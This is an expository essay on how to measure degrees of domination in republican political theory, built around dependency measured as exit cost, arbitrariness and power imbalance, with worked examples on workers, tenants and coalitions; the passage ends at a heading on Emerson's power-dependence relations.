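# Measuring Degrees of Domination by Dependency, Arbitrariness and Power Imbalance

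## What domination is and how it can come in degrees

In political philosophy, people are dominated when another party has the power to interfere in their choices and nothing suitably constrains that power, whether or not the party uses it. Slavery is the standard example, but philosophers also apply the word to the relations between tyrants and their people, men and women in patriarchal societies, and some employers and their workers. The recent literature grew out of work by the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner, who drew on writers from Cicero through Machiavelli to the American founders. The central claim of their school, republicanism, is that people are free to the extent that nobody dominates them.

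### The kind master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes an enslaved man whose master leaves him alone, though the law allows the master to whip him for any reason or none. It uses this case to challenge an older idea of liberty, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, on which people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with their choices. By that standard the man has a good deal of freedom, and more than people enslaved to a brutal master. If he learned over the years how to stay on his master's good side, and so suffered less interference each year, his freedom would also be growing. Republicans grant that his life would be getting better but deny that he would be getting any freer, since he would only have gained skill at living under a master.

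The same goes for a colony whose imperial ruler doesn't bother to govern it. Joseph Priestley said of the lightly governed American colonies that the power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, made the same point when he said that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that this is a loss of freedom even though nobody has stopped the man from doing anything. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his own discretion. Even if every door stays open, anyone who walks through needs the doorkeeper's permission, so the doorkeeper has what Pettit calls standby control over the choice. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the example of an employer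 who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses, at election time, to let her speak. He argues that she has latitude but not liberty, because the employer still controls her choice.

Pettit's best-known definition, quoted in Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019), has three clauses. One party has dominating power over another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. In the 2026 paper, Pettit counts four things as interference: removing an option, replacing it with another (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening any of these. "Arbitrary" means unchecked. Pettit warns against the common mistake of confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" would express a judgement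 on the acts themselves. A master who gives only wise and considerate orders still holds arbitrary power, because nothing outside his own will keeps the orders that way.

Several critics, among them Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think that talk of domination is a roundabout way of talking about how secure a person is against interference. If they are right, the assessor (the researcher, regulator, auditor or AI system that applies the measure) should measure domination by estimating how likely interference is and how bad it would be. Republicans reply that one can lower the expected amount of interference by improving the master's character or by reducing his power, and that only reducing his power reduces domination.

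An assessor who accepts this reply cannot give a power-holder credit for a good record. A kind master and a brutal one get the same score so long as the law and the circumstances give them the same power. The enslaved still have every reason to prefer the kind master, because the score is not meant to cover everything that matters to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a community that regulates daily life in minute detail, always under known and non-arbitrary rules. Its members suffer very little domination, but few people would want to join them.

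### Lovett's account

The political theorist Frank Lovett puts more emphasis than Pettit's definition does on why people subject to power do not simply leave. In *Domination and Distributive Justice* (2009), he described domination, roughly, as the arbitrary power that some persons or groups wield over others who depend on them. His fuller definition, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), is that people experience domination "to the extent that" they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. Blunt (2015) reports in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* that Lovett breaks this definition into five conditions, each necessary and all together sufficient. For measurement, these conditions reduce to three components.

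The first element, dependency, presupposes a social relationship, which Lovett defines narrowly as one in which the best thing for one party to do depends on what the other does or is likely to do. In *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, Cotton gives the example of a worker, who is in a social relationship with the boss because the worker has to think about how the boss will react before asking for overtime. A customer at a busy station newsstand is not in a social relationship with the seller, because he will pay the same price whether he grovels or scowls. Cotton also points out the uncomfortable implication that a factory that pollutes a neighbouring farm, and would go on doing so whatever the farmer did, is not in a social relationship with him and so cannot dominate him, however much harm it does.

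The more a subject would lose by leaving a relationship, the more they depend on it. This loss, called the exit cost, is measured against the best alternative open to them and includes the cost of the move. An employee with a private fortune may put up with a lot from her boss, but on Lovett's account he does not dominate her, because she could do without the job. In Blunt's summary, a subject can be dependent without being completely trapped, as long as the cost of leaving is unreasonably high.

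The next component is an imbalance of power, meaning that the power-holder can do more to the subject than the subject can do in return. Lovett required it in 2010 and has since dropped it.

The last factor is arbitrariness, the extent to which the power-holder's use of power is unconstrained. In his 2010 book, Lovett asks whether the power is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. Other theorists ask who controls it, or whose interests it has to serve. Cotton contrasts a slave-master with an employer in an uncompetitive labour market. Both direct people who would find it hard to leave. But the labour contract and workplace regulation limit how the employer may use a worker, and the need to make a profit limits, at least to some degree, the ends he can use her for, whereas a slave-master can indulge his cruelty.

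All three components concern how the relationship is set up, not the power-holder's temperament or the subject's state of mind. So Lovett agrees with republicans that a kind master still dominates.

### What "other things equal" means

The phrase "to the extent that" makes domination a matter of degree. On Lovett's account, other things equal, people are more dominated the more they would lose by leaving, the greater the imbalance of power, and the less constrained the power-holder is. Republicans generally accept that domination comes in degrees, but it is a separate question whether a measure should produce a degree or a status that a person either has or lacks. Lazar (2021) writes in *Micro-domination* that domination is "not an all-or-nothing affair" and illustrates this by changing one feature of a relationship at a time. For example, as a wife spends years at home, her skills lose value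 on the job market. Even if her husband does nothing new, his domination of her grows because she would lose more by divorcing.

Two made-up pairs show what it takes to hold the rest fixed. In the first, two tenants rent identical flats from one landlord. Neither lease lets him evict, but he decides when to make repairs, how long the heating runs and when to let himself in. Applicants are queuing for both flats, so he would lose nothing if either tenant left. One tenant can leave at a week's notice, while the other would have to pay a year's rent to break the lease. The landlord can do the same things to both, under the same rules, and neither can do anything to him. Only the cost of leaving differs, so the tenant who would have to pay a year's rent suffers more domination.

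The other pair builds on a complaint that Pettit raises and Cotton quotes, about a parent on welfare whose children get meal vouchers, or don't, at the whim of a counter clerk. Suppose that in two such offices the parent needs the vouchers equally badly and can get them nowhere else, and the clerk can withhold up to a month's supply. In one office the clerk decides as he pleases. In the other he may withhold vouchers only on published grounds, and an inspector checks every refusal and reverses any that falls outside them. The offices differ only in arbitrariness, at least on Lovett's rule-based understanding of it. The inspector has to act unprompted, because if the parent could summon him, she would have some power over the clerk, and the power imbalance would differ too.

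More natural examples do not isolate dependency as cleanly. A rich employee and a poor one doing the same job for the same firm differ in exit cost, but they also differ in the balance of power, because dismissal would hurt the poor employee far more and so the firm can do more to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) mentions Pamela Pansardi's suggestion that dependency and power imbalance may not be separate conditions, because one party's power over another may come from controlling things that the other can get nowhere else.

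Arbitrariness and power similarly overlap. Lazar imagines a country weakening its laws against domestic violence and treats the change as an increase in the husband's power to interfere. An assessor could just as well treat it as the loss of a constraint, and recording it as both would count one change twice.

### What a measure would be for

The simplest use of degrees of domination is to compare whether the workers in one industry, or the tenants under one legal regime, suffer more domination than those in another. Lovett's theory of justice needs more than such comparisons. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), in its notice of his book (2012), quotes his principle that a society is just to the extent that its basic structure keeps the "expected sum total domination" among present and future members as low as possible, with each member's domination counting equally. Minimising that sum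 requires some way of telling larger amounts of domination from smaller ones.

Choosing between reforms raises the same need on a smaller scale. Republican remedies either curb the power-holder's arbitrary power or reduce the subject's dependency. For the workplace, Lovett favours reducing dependency through an unconditional basic income that would let anyone under a domineering boss quit. BIEN notes that he found the right level of the grant "a more difficult problem than one might expect". Cotton objects that a ban on labour contracts that make domination possible would serve the republican ideal equally well, so Lovett's theory gives no reason to prefer either policy without borrowing some other value, such as equality. Part of this objection is empirical. If an affordable basic income were shown to remove more or less domination than regulating contracts does, the theory would favour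 whichever policy removed more. If the two removed the same amount, Cotton would be right that the choice depends on some other value.

A third use is ranking concentrations of power, for instance by asking which employers, ministries or companies that control the most capable AI systems dominate others most. This is the most ambitious of the three uses because the relationships differ in almost every respect at once, so comparisons that hold other things equal help very little.

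It can be hard to say which of two workers is more dominated. A miner lives in a town with one employer, and leaving would mean selling his house at a loss and moving his family. But his union's agreement lets the company dismiss him only on listed grounds and after a hearing. A courier works through one of several delivery apps and could switch to another within a week, but the company behind her app can close her account without giving a reason. The miner is more dependent, while the courier faces more arbitrary power. Lovett's comparative claim doesn't settle which of them is more dominated, because it applies only when the other components are equal. To rank them, an assessor also needs a view about how much constraint on a company's power offsets a given difficulty of leaving. The assessor could also decline to rank them.

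The claim also does not fix a unit for any single component. Lovett's book includes an appendix of formal models, but the definition describes a structure of power and would hold whether exit cost were counted in months of wages or on a scale from one to five. Lazar's examples show that a measure also has to account for the range of the power and what is at stake in it, either within the three components or alongside them. A landlord who could evict a tenant over her cooking or her choice of books would dominate her more than one who can evict only for unpaid rent, because his power would reach more of her choices. An employer who may decide whether staff at a chemical plant work without protective clothing has power over a weightier choice than one who decides whether they may wear jewellery.

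An assessor first decides whose power over whom to score, then estimates the three components for that relationship: how much the subject would lose by leaving, how far the power-holder's capacity to act on the subject exceeds the subject's capacity to respond, and what constrains the power-holder. The assessor then has to decide whether to combine these into one severity score for how badly the subject is dominated, and whether to report a degree or a pass or fail. The last step is to add up scores across a society, and any earlier mistake carries through to the total.

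## Deciding whose power over whom to score

An assessor has to name a power-holder, a subject and the choices at stake before estimating any of the three components. This is easy for a master and a slave, but harder when the power-holder is a group, because some critics argue that if groups count as power-holders, nearly everyone is dominated by someone.

### The coalition problem

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines three masters and one slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. Suppose one master is ready to interfere and the other two are benevolent and refuse. Simpson argues that each benevolent master dominates the slave, because either could expose him to interference by changing her mind. The hostile master does not, because her decision makes no difference while the others refuse. Now suppose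 all three are benevolent. No single change of mind would expose the slave to interference, but a joint one would, so he still has reason to keep the goodwill of all three. Simpson concludes that the three dominate him together.

Republican reasoning about masters also applies to any group strong enough to overpower someone. The customers in a café could throw out whoever walks in next. If only their decency stops them, republicans cannot count that as protection, because they don't count a master's decency either. Keith Dowding called a closely related difficulty the coalition problem. It is as much a problem for measuring domination as for theories of it. If a measure counts every such group as a power-holder, even presidents and generals will have as many groups with power over them as anyone else, and the scores will no longer show who is more dominated.

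An assessor could try to score only individuals and organisations. Christian List and Philip Pettit use the term "group agent" for a group with something like a mind of its own. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) summarises the idea as a group whose members have organised themselves so that it reliably forms common judgements, keeps coherent purposes and coordinates their efforts. A corporation or a state qualifies, but the café customers do not.

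Simpson argues that republicans cannot escape the problem this way. They rely on citizens to use voting, protest and, as a last resort, revolution to stop the state from dominating them, but the citizens of a country are not a group agent. They only hold power together, like holidaymakers on a beach who can rescue a swimmer by forming a chain, though none could do it alone. If unorganised groups have no real powers, nothing checks the state, and it dominates everyone. If they do have such powers, a people strong enough to check its government is also strong enough to turn on any one citizen, and so dominates every citizen.

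### Latent teams

Lovett and Pettit reply that a shared wish does not give a group the ability to act on it. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, near the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her. Two people who want to attack her cannot do it together unless each knows of the other's wish and both can see a way to act on it, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out is risky, because someone who asks a neighbour to join in may well end up isolated. Lovett and Pettit call a group that meets these conditions a capable team. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, similarly distinguish latent teams, which would act if their members cared enough, from mere multitudes, which would not.

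A capable team can dominate someone before it has done anything. Lovett and Pettit describe a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where the white customers all know that if one of them tells a Black customer to leave, the others will back him up. The white customers dominate the Black customer even if none of them says anything.

The same conditions provide an answer to the argument about the people. In a healthy democracy, citizens know that many others would support a protest against a government that broke the constitution, and civic groups stand ready to organise it. Someone who tried to mobilise the country against one random person would have no such support, and the same norms and groups would probably turn against him. This answer works for the random citizen but is much weaker for members of a despised minority, against whom the majority may already have the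 shared understanding that the café customers have. So whether "the people" belongs on the list of power-holders is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between groups of subjects.

Simpson and his critics differ mainly over what to imagine changing. Simpson takes any group that could coordinate and asks what would happen if all its members intended to attack together, so his test assumes they have already found each other. His critics change what each person wants but not what each knows about the others. Their version suits measurement better because an assessor can look for evidence that people have a way of coordinating.

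Counting only groups that have already formed a team has an awkward result when the group is small. Three masters who have never discussed a slave could do so over dinner. Lovett and Pettit accept that he might have good reason to fear them, but say that he fears the likelihood of their forming a team, and that they do not dominate him until they do. An assessor can handle this by counting any team likely to form within the period the score covers.

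### Whom the subject can safely ignore

Ingham and Lovett also give a game-theoretic model of when an ability to interfere amounts to domination. Suppose Ana owns a bakery and employs Tom, who would like to wear a union badge at work. Before he decides, Ana can threaten to fire him if he wears it. The number *v* is how much she wants the badge gone. It can take any value, and is negative if she likes the badge. The number *c* is how much she wants to avoid making the threat, say 2 because the conversation would be awkward. She makes the threat if *v* is greater than *c*.

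Ana has the ability to frustrate Tom's choice if two conditions hold:

1. Tom would take the badge off if she made the threat, even though he would rather wear it.
2. Ana would make the threat if she minded the badge enough.

Her actual *v* does not matter. She may be fond of unions and still have the ability.

The model then needs a test of whether anything constrains that ability enough. Ingham and Lovett call each possible value of *v* a type of Ana, and the types with a *v* above 2 would make the threat. A set of types is ignorable if nothing significant would change in practice if it became common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) that the power-holder is not one of them. If Ana can fire Tom at will, the threatening types are not ignorable, because if it were common knowledge that she would never make the threat, Tom would put the badge on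 and stop trying to read her mood. So she dominates him in this choice.

Now suppose the law punishes such threats with a long prison sentence, which raises *c* to 1,000. Ana would go ahead only if her *v* were above 1,000. Nobody arranges their life around that possibility, so ruling it out would change nothing, and Ana does not dominate Tom.

The test also covers the behaviour of third parties. A wife may be certain that her gentle husband will never use his legal power to stop her from working. But employers who do not know he is gentle have less reason to recruit her, so she has less reason to train. Common knowledge of his gentleness would change their behaviour and hers, so on this account he still dominates her.

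Suppose the bakery now has two owners, Ana and Ruth, who must both sign any new workplace rule. Signing lowers each owner's payoff by 2, and removing the badge raises it by 5. If both sign, Tom takes the badge off and each owner ends up with 5 − 2 = 3. If only one signs, she loses 2 and the badge stays. If neither signs, both get 0.

Ingham and Lovett focus on two equilibria of this game, meaning patterns of behaviour in which neither owner would gain by changing only her own choice. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sign whenever each values the result at 2 or more. In the second, each owner expects the other to refuse, so neither ever signs. Raising both values from 5 to 500 would not change this, because one signature alone achieves nothing. Condition 2 therefore fails in the second equilibrium, and the owners do not dominate Tom.

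Owners who share an office will rarely get stuck like this, but strangers in a restaurant usually will, as will firms in a perfectly competitive market. The firms could price a customer out if they all cut output, but none of them would cut output alone. Ingham and Lovett say that laws against price-fixing matter because they keep firms from organising.

The assessor has to test an organised group as a whole. Suppose an employee keeps her job only if every member of a committee votes for her. Learning that all the members are friendly may change a great deal, even if learning that one of them is friendly changes nothing.

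### Does "safe to ignore" mean "not dominated"?

Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, object that a power-holder can be ignorable and still dominate. They imagine a society where husbands may legally confine their wives. One husband doesn't want to confine his wife, who is terminally ill and so depressed that she does not care whether she can go out. Nobody else cares either. If it became common knowledge that he would never confine her, nobody would act differently, so the possibility that he is a type who would confine her is ignorable. They argue that he still dominates her because he could legally confine her at any time.

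I think this succeeds against the definition as Ingham and Lovett wrote it, and it matters for more than odd cases.

A test that looks for changes in behaviour will miss domination wherever people have given up on an option. A natural fix is to run the test on an imagined subject who wants the option. This fits the republican view, since Lovett and Pettit say that protection must survive changes in the subject's preferences as well as the power-holder's. But the assessor then has to estimate the imagined subject's behaviour instead of observing it.

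Jafarov and Huseynli also reject Ingham and Lovett's claim that the model escapes from probability. In the case of the gentle husband, the employers stand in the wife's way and are quite likely to turn her down. If their behaviour is part of what makes her unfree, it belongs in the estimate of how likely interference is. This is a fair point about the example, but it is less convincing for a slave who wins over his master by flattery, since nobody then interferes with him. Liberals can answer that he has still lost the option of doing as he likes without flattering anyone.

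### When nobody in particular holds the power

Sometimes the person who deals with the subject has no discretion. Blunt separates the source of domination, which can be personal (a gun) or social (an institution), from its site. The site is interactional if one party can act arbitrarily towards another, and systemic if the arbitrary power lies in setting the rules. This gives four combinations:

| | Interactional site | Systemic site |
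|---|---|---|
| Personal source | A lone gunman robs a passer-by | A gunman robs a passer-by, and an accomplice will hit him if he breaks his own rule of "your money or your life" |
| Social source | Legal slavery | A discriminatory regime with public, impartially enforced laws |

Blunt's example of a systemic site is a state that bars members of minority sects from its best universities. The admissions officer who turns a student away only applies the law. Blunt calls her an agent of domination, not a dominating agent, and attributes the domination to those who shaped the rules. Lovett would call such a regime unfair but not dominating, so the assessor's view of arbitrariness affects whom they list. Blunt also imagines a legislator who dies after writing the laws and leaves machines to enforce them, and tentatively accepts that this could be domination without a dominating agent. Other theorists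 go further and hold that social structures themselves dominate.

Markets raise the same difficulty. In *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, Jaarte describes a newly elected government that promises higher corporate taxes and stronger unions. Hundreds of investors, without consulting each other, signal that they will move their money abroad, and the government backs down for fear of a recession. Jaarte points to François Mitterrand's 1981 government in France, which dropped many of its economic promises, with capital flight playing a central role.

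No single investor in Jaarte's example could have forced this, and the investors are neither a group agent nor a team. Jaarte still calls it domination by a "diffuse collective" of people who share a disposition to behave in a certain way. They dominate others if that disposition amounts to uncontrolled interference with the others' basic liberties and the others have no similar power over them.

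On Ingham and Lovett's account, these investors are a mere multitude and dominate nobody. Jaarte avoids the coalition problem by counting only what the members are disposed to do, so investors who would stay put do not dominate, although a kind master still does. Jaarte accepts this consequence and lets sceptics call the phenomenon quasi-domination. An assessor should report it separately, because a score that depends on actual dispositions measures something different from one that ignores them.

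Some cases that look leaderless do have power-holders. In another of Jaarte's examples, two chemical plants are about to dump waste that is harmless alone but poisons a river's fish when mixed. Each owner offers not to dump if a fisherman pays $1,000 a month. Jaarte treats the owners as a diffuse collective, since neither can force the fisherman to pay that owner rather than the other. But so long as one owner is going to dump, the other decides whether the fish live, much like a benevolent master whose hostile colleague is ready to act. The assessor could score each owner separately and treat the other's fee as the price of escaping that owner's power. No single investor in the capital flight case can decide the outcome in this way.

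### Writing down the case

For each score, the assessor should write down one power-holder, one subject, the choices at stake and the period covered. The power-holder should be a person, an organisation or a team that can already act together. If someone only applies a rule, the assessor should also look for whoever can change it.

The choices should include those that the power-holder can influence by threat. In Jaarte's example, a landlord who can evict a tenant at will can use the threat of eviction to dictate her vote in a country with open ballots.

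The period matters because some power is brief or narrow. Lovett and Pettit contrast a master, who can interfere in more or less all of a slave's choices, with a mugger, who has power over someone only while the two are alone in the park.

Take a made-up parcel firm with two owners, a depot manager and a regulator. The owners revise the staff handbook every January, and it binds everyone, including them, until the next revision. It requires the manager to dismiss any driver who is late three times, but lets her set the weekly rosters. The regulator can suspend a driver's permit, though only on published grounds and with a right of appeal. For one driver, the results might look like this:

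| Power-holder | Choice at stake | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Arriving late | March | Little to score, because she has to follow the handbook |
| Manager | Which days to work | March | High arbitrariness, because she sets the roster as she likes |
| Owners | Arriving late | March | Little to score, because the handbook binds them too |
| Owners | Arriving late | Two years | High arbitrariness, because they can rewrite the rule |
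| Regulator | Driving for any firm | Two years | Low arbitrariness, but a driver could escape only by changing occupation |

An assessor who scored the owners' power over lateness in March would find hardly any domination, while one who scored it over two years would find a good deal, though the firm had not changed. The regulator's power over the driver and its power over the owners are separate relationships, so the regulator can also appear in the owners' rows, as a constraint on them, without being counted twice.

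If the subject were the company, the regulator might score much higher, since it might be able to close the depot. But Ingham and Lovett point out that republicans do not usually care about the freedom of corporations, so the assessor would have to ask which people the closure would hurt.

The table would also change if 40,000 shareholders who never meet or vote replaced the two owners. The shareholders would be a mere multitude, so the board that rewrites the handbook would take the owners' place. If the board held wages down because it expected those shareholders to sell whenever pay rose, the assessor would record that pressure separately, as a possible case of domination by a diffuse collective.

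## Measuring dependency by the cost of leaving

Once the assessor has named a power-holder, a subject and a period, they can write the subject's dependency as a sum:

exit cost = value of staying − value of the best alternative + cost of the move

The cost of the move includes the time and money spent searching, any penalty for leaving, the lost value of anything the subject has built up that is worth less elsewhere, such as seniority, and the risk that the move turns out badly. Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017), which defends exit as a protection against domination, cites a similar list from Nien-hê Hsieh, who is sceptical of exit: the costs of search and transition, and the risk of unemployment and poverty.

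### A worked example

Suppose Nadia, a laboratory technician at a hospital, takes home $3,000 a month. She could move to a clinic in the same town that pays $2,600. She could also move to a hospital in another city that pays $3,100, but rent there is $300 higher, so the job is worth $2,800 to her. Either job would start after a month without pay. Whichever she took, her employer would reclaim a $1,000 training fee. Over one year, her losses would be:

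| | Clinic in town | Hospital in another city |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay, after rent | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| A month without pay | $2,600 | $2,800 |
| Training fee | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Moving house | $0 | $4,000 |
| Total | $8,400 | $10,200 |

The job in the other city is worth more each month, but the clinic is the better alternative once the cost of moving is included, so Nadia's exit cost is $8,400. Over three years, the other hospital becomes the better alternative, and her exit cost would be $15,000, compared with $18,000 if she went to the clinic.

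The pay figures already include some losses. If Nadia spent years learning to run a machine that only her hospital owns, that may be why the clinic would pay her less. In that case, listing the lost skill separately would count the same loss twice.

$8,400 spread over a year is $700 a month. The hospital could cut her pay by that much, or make the job worse by an equivalent amount, before she would be better off leaving. Economists estimate the same quantity by observing how many workers quit when pay falls.

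Taken literally, the formula gives a lower dependency score for a brutal master than for a kind one with the same powers. Suppose Nadia's manager shouts at her every day, and she would give up $300 a month to make it stop. That takes $3,600 off the value of staying for a year, so her exit cost falls to $4,800. The assessor should instead assume the same standard of treatment under both managers when valuing staying, for instance the terms of the contract plus ordinary courtesy.

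### Dollars, shares and the subject's own estimate

For comparing rich and poor subjects, a loss as a share of savings plus a year's pay is a better measure than the dollar figure. Suppose Nadia has $12,000 in savings and a colleague on the same pay has $84,000. A loss of $8,400 is then a 17.5% share for Nadia and a 7% share for her colleague. Including a year's pay keeps the measure usable for people with no savings.

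The assessor could also ask Nadia for the smallest payment that would persuade her to leave. She might say $20,000, because she would miss her colleagues and expects a long search. Cotton reports that Lovett counts exit costs as the subject sees them. Drugge (2025), in *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?*, does the same, and argues that people judge a loss against their current position as well as by how close it would bring them to poverty. They are loss averse, meaning that a loss hurts them more than an equal gain would please them, and their rent and bills match their present salary. So a well-paid worker may have good reason to fear dismissal even if a safety net would keep her out of poverty.

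The subject's own estimate of the cost of leaving is probably the best guide to when she would give in to a threat. But using it makes the score depend on her state of mind, which the rest of Lovett's account tries to exclude. A worker who wrongly believes that another job is waiting for her would score as barely dependent until she was fired. It is safer to use the share of resources as the main figure and record the subject's estimate beside it. A large gap between the two is worth investigating, since the power-holder may be misleading people about their prospects elsewhere.

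### Which alternatives to count

Suppose a private laboratory near Nadia's flat would match her pay and could hire her after a month. Her exit cost would be only $4,000, a month's pay plus the training fee, but she has never heard of the laboratory. Taylor treats ignorance as an obstacle to leaving like any other, and suggests that public agencies collect and publish information about job openings. By the same reasoning, an assessor can count any alternative that an ordinary search would find, and add the cost of the search.

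It is harder to decide whether an alternative is good enough to count. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch argues that workers who own no productive property have no "reasonable alternative" to selling their labour. To define "reasonable", Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, starts with the philosopher G.A. Cohen, for whom an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than the present option and particularly bad. Cohen compares options by expected utility, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Serena Olsaretti suggests ruling out any option that sacrifices a basic need. Bryan accepts that both standards leave borderline cases and that risks such as sexual harassment are hard to quantify.

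A floor makes little difference when the subject's present position is decent, because the formula already gives a terrible alternative a low value. It matters when staying is terrible too. If a live-in servant goes hungry in one household and would go slightly hungrier in the next, the formula gives her a tiny exit cost. With a floor, the next household doesn't count as an alternative, and if she can reach nothing better, the assessor records that she has no acceptable exit.

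The figures so far also assume that the job search goes as planned. Drugge points out that people don't know how long they will be out of work, so the exit costs they perceive depend on the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Suppose Nadia has an 80% chance of starting at the clinic after one month and a 20% chance of starting after six. The longer search would raise her exit cost to $21,400, and her expected exit cost would be $11,000.

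The average is the natural figure for comparing large groups, but it doesn't show that six months without pay would probably use up Nadia's savings. An assessor could report the average and also whether any outcome with at least, say, a one in ten chance would leave the subject unable to pay for necessities. Some cut-off of this kind is needed because nearly everyone would be ruined in the worst case.

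### Making it cheaper to leave

Lovett argues for an unconditional basic income, a regular payment with no means test or work requirement, because it would let workers afford to quit. He thinks this is safer than regulating workplaces. In a passage that Taylor quotes, he predicts that the wealthy would keep finding subtler ways to turn their advantage into domination, and that a state strong enough to stop them might itself dominate people. Cotton answers that regulators who follow known rules do not hold arbitrary power on Lovett's own definition, and that collecting the tax for a basic income might be at least as intrusive as regulation.

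A basic income of $1,000 a month would not change Nadia's exit cost in dollars. She would receive it whether she stayed or left, so her exit cost would still be $8,400, leaving aside the taxes that fund the payment. As a share of her resources, it would fall only from 17.5% to 14%. The payment would make more difference to her worst case, because she would still have some income during six months without wages. A high enough payment would also make living without a job an acceptable alternative. So Lovett's argument needs a measure that gives extra weight to falling below a decent minimum.

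Unemployment insurance does lower the dollar figure, because it pays people only when they are out of work. Drugge cites an OECD average for 2022 of 65% of previous income for a single, childless worker on two-thirds of the mean wage. At that rate, the month between jobs would cost Nadia $650 instead of $2,600, and her exit cost would be $6,450. But someone who quits may not qualify. Drugge concludes that replacing unemployment insurance with a basic income would make well-insured workers more dependent on their employers but help part-time and gig workers whom the insurance often excludes. It would also free claimants from officials who have discretion over their benefits.

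Other critics say that a basic income would not make up for lost status or, in some countries, lost health insurance, and that a small one would not let anyone quit for good. *Freedom, exit and basic income* responds by distinguishing policies that eliminate domination from those that only reduce or mitigate it. Lovett treats dependency as a matter of degree, so a modest payment can reduce it even if few people could live on the money.

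Taylor makes a broader case, covering marriages and local governments as well as jobs. When both sides know that the subject can easily leave, the power-holder has a reason to listen to her before she goes. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is somewhat obliged to them all but not absolutely dependent on any one of them. To make exit easier, he proposes stronger competition law, vouchers for moving to another area, grants of seed capital and a basic income. He also borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's warning that when only the best-placed people can leave, those who remain lose their most effective critics. An assessor should therefore calculate exit costs for the worst-placed members of a group rather than rely on the average.

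Making it easier to leave does not always reduce domination, because a reform may make leaving easier for the power-holder too. Suppose few women can find paid work and the state offers no support. A law that allowed quick divorce and abolished maintenance payments would let a husband leave at little cost, but it would raise his wife's cost of leaving because she would lose her income.

The same worry applies to Taylor's proposal to let employers dismiss workers without giving a reason, which would make the threat of dismissal easier to carry out. Taylor replies that rules against dismissal discourage hiring, so without them a worker who lost her job should find another sooner. The disagreement is over whether the shorter search is worth more to workers than the protection they would give up. An assessor can compare the two by recalculating both sides' exit costs under each set of rules.

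### Leaving one power-holder for another like it

In a perfectly competitive labour market, many employers offer the same job and a worker can switch between them without losing anything. Lovett wrote that nobody would dominate anyone under these conditions, since nobody would depend on anyone else. Cotton tests this claim with a fast-growing region of a poor country, where new factories open every day but there are few workplace regulations and no safety net. The workers' contracts specify so little that managers can treat the workers almost exactly as they like. A worker can leave one factory for another, but will find the same conditions there.

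Suppose every factory pays $300 for 25 days' work a month, and changing factories costs a worker two days' pay, or $24. Her only other option is to return to her family's farm, which would cost her a single $40 bus fare and give her a living worth $120 a month. Over a year, returning would leave her $2,200 worse off. She can therefore leave any one factory at little cost, but she cannot afford to leave factory work altogether. Arnold's *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* discusses Marx's version of this complaint, that workers belong to the capitalist class and not to any one capitalist.

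Taylor would reply that workers who can choose between employers can also choose how much discretion their boss has. A diner who orders the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant is not at the chef's mercy, because he could have eaten from a set menu elsewhere. A worker can likewise accept a boss with wide discretion when other employers offer more predictable terms, perhaps at lower pay. This is a good reply where such employers exist, but Cotton's region has none, and a worker who can barely feed herself could not afford the lower pay anyway. So the assessor should find out whether the employers within reach differ in how much discretion they give managers, and how much pay a worker gives up for more predictable terms.

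To correct for cases like Cotton's, the assessor can calculate a second exit cost that counts only alternatives outside the class of similar power-holders. The class should include every party that would have similar power over the same choices, under constraints no better than the present ones. A factory with a union contract that fixed hours and leave would fall outside the class, even though it is also an employer. A company that could switch AI providers in a day, but only to another that was equally unconstrained, would have a low exit cost from each provider and possibly a very high one from the class. If the assessor drew the class too widely, by including everyone who might supply the subject with a living, almost everybody would count as completely dependent.

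The option outside the class also needs checking for domination. Bryan argues that people who don't have to sell their labour may still need other people's cooperation or permission to produce anything. If the worker's family rents its farm from a landlord who can take it back whenever he likes, she would escape the factory manager's arbitrary power only by becoming subject to the landlord's.

A high cost of leaving the class does not by itself show that a worker is dominated. Jubb (2008), in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power*, argues that either a right to leave the labour market or effective power within it would guarantee republican freedom in markets. So if leaving the class is costly, the assessor should check whether workers have enough bargaining power to refuse bad terms.

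The assessor should report both exit costs and not average them, because they measure different things. One manager can make the worker lose $24 by firing her, while escaping this kind of power would cost her $2,200. The high second figure does not make the factories a joint power-holder, since nothing organises them to act together.

That changes if they agree not to hire workers whom another factory has fired. Taylor quotes Pettit's observation that many nineteenth-century employers could blacklist people in this way. Taylor also gives a milder, recent example, in which Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed not to solicit one another's employees. Under a full blacklist, being fired would cost the worker $2,200, and the assessor should use that figure to score the factories together as a team.

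## Measuring the imbalance of power

A subject's exit cost measures what they would lose if the relationship ended, but not what the power-holder would lose. A worker whom the firm could hardly replace can refuse a demand that a more easily replaced colleague with the same exit cost would have to accept. Measuring the imbalance of power therefore requires comparing what each side would lose. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed a simple way to do this in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962).

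### Power as the other side's dependence

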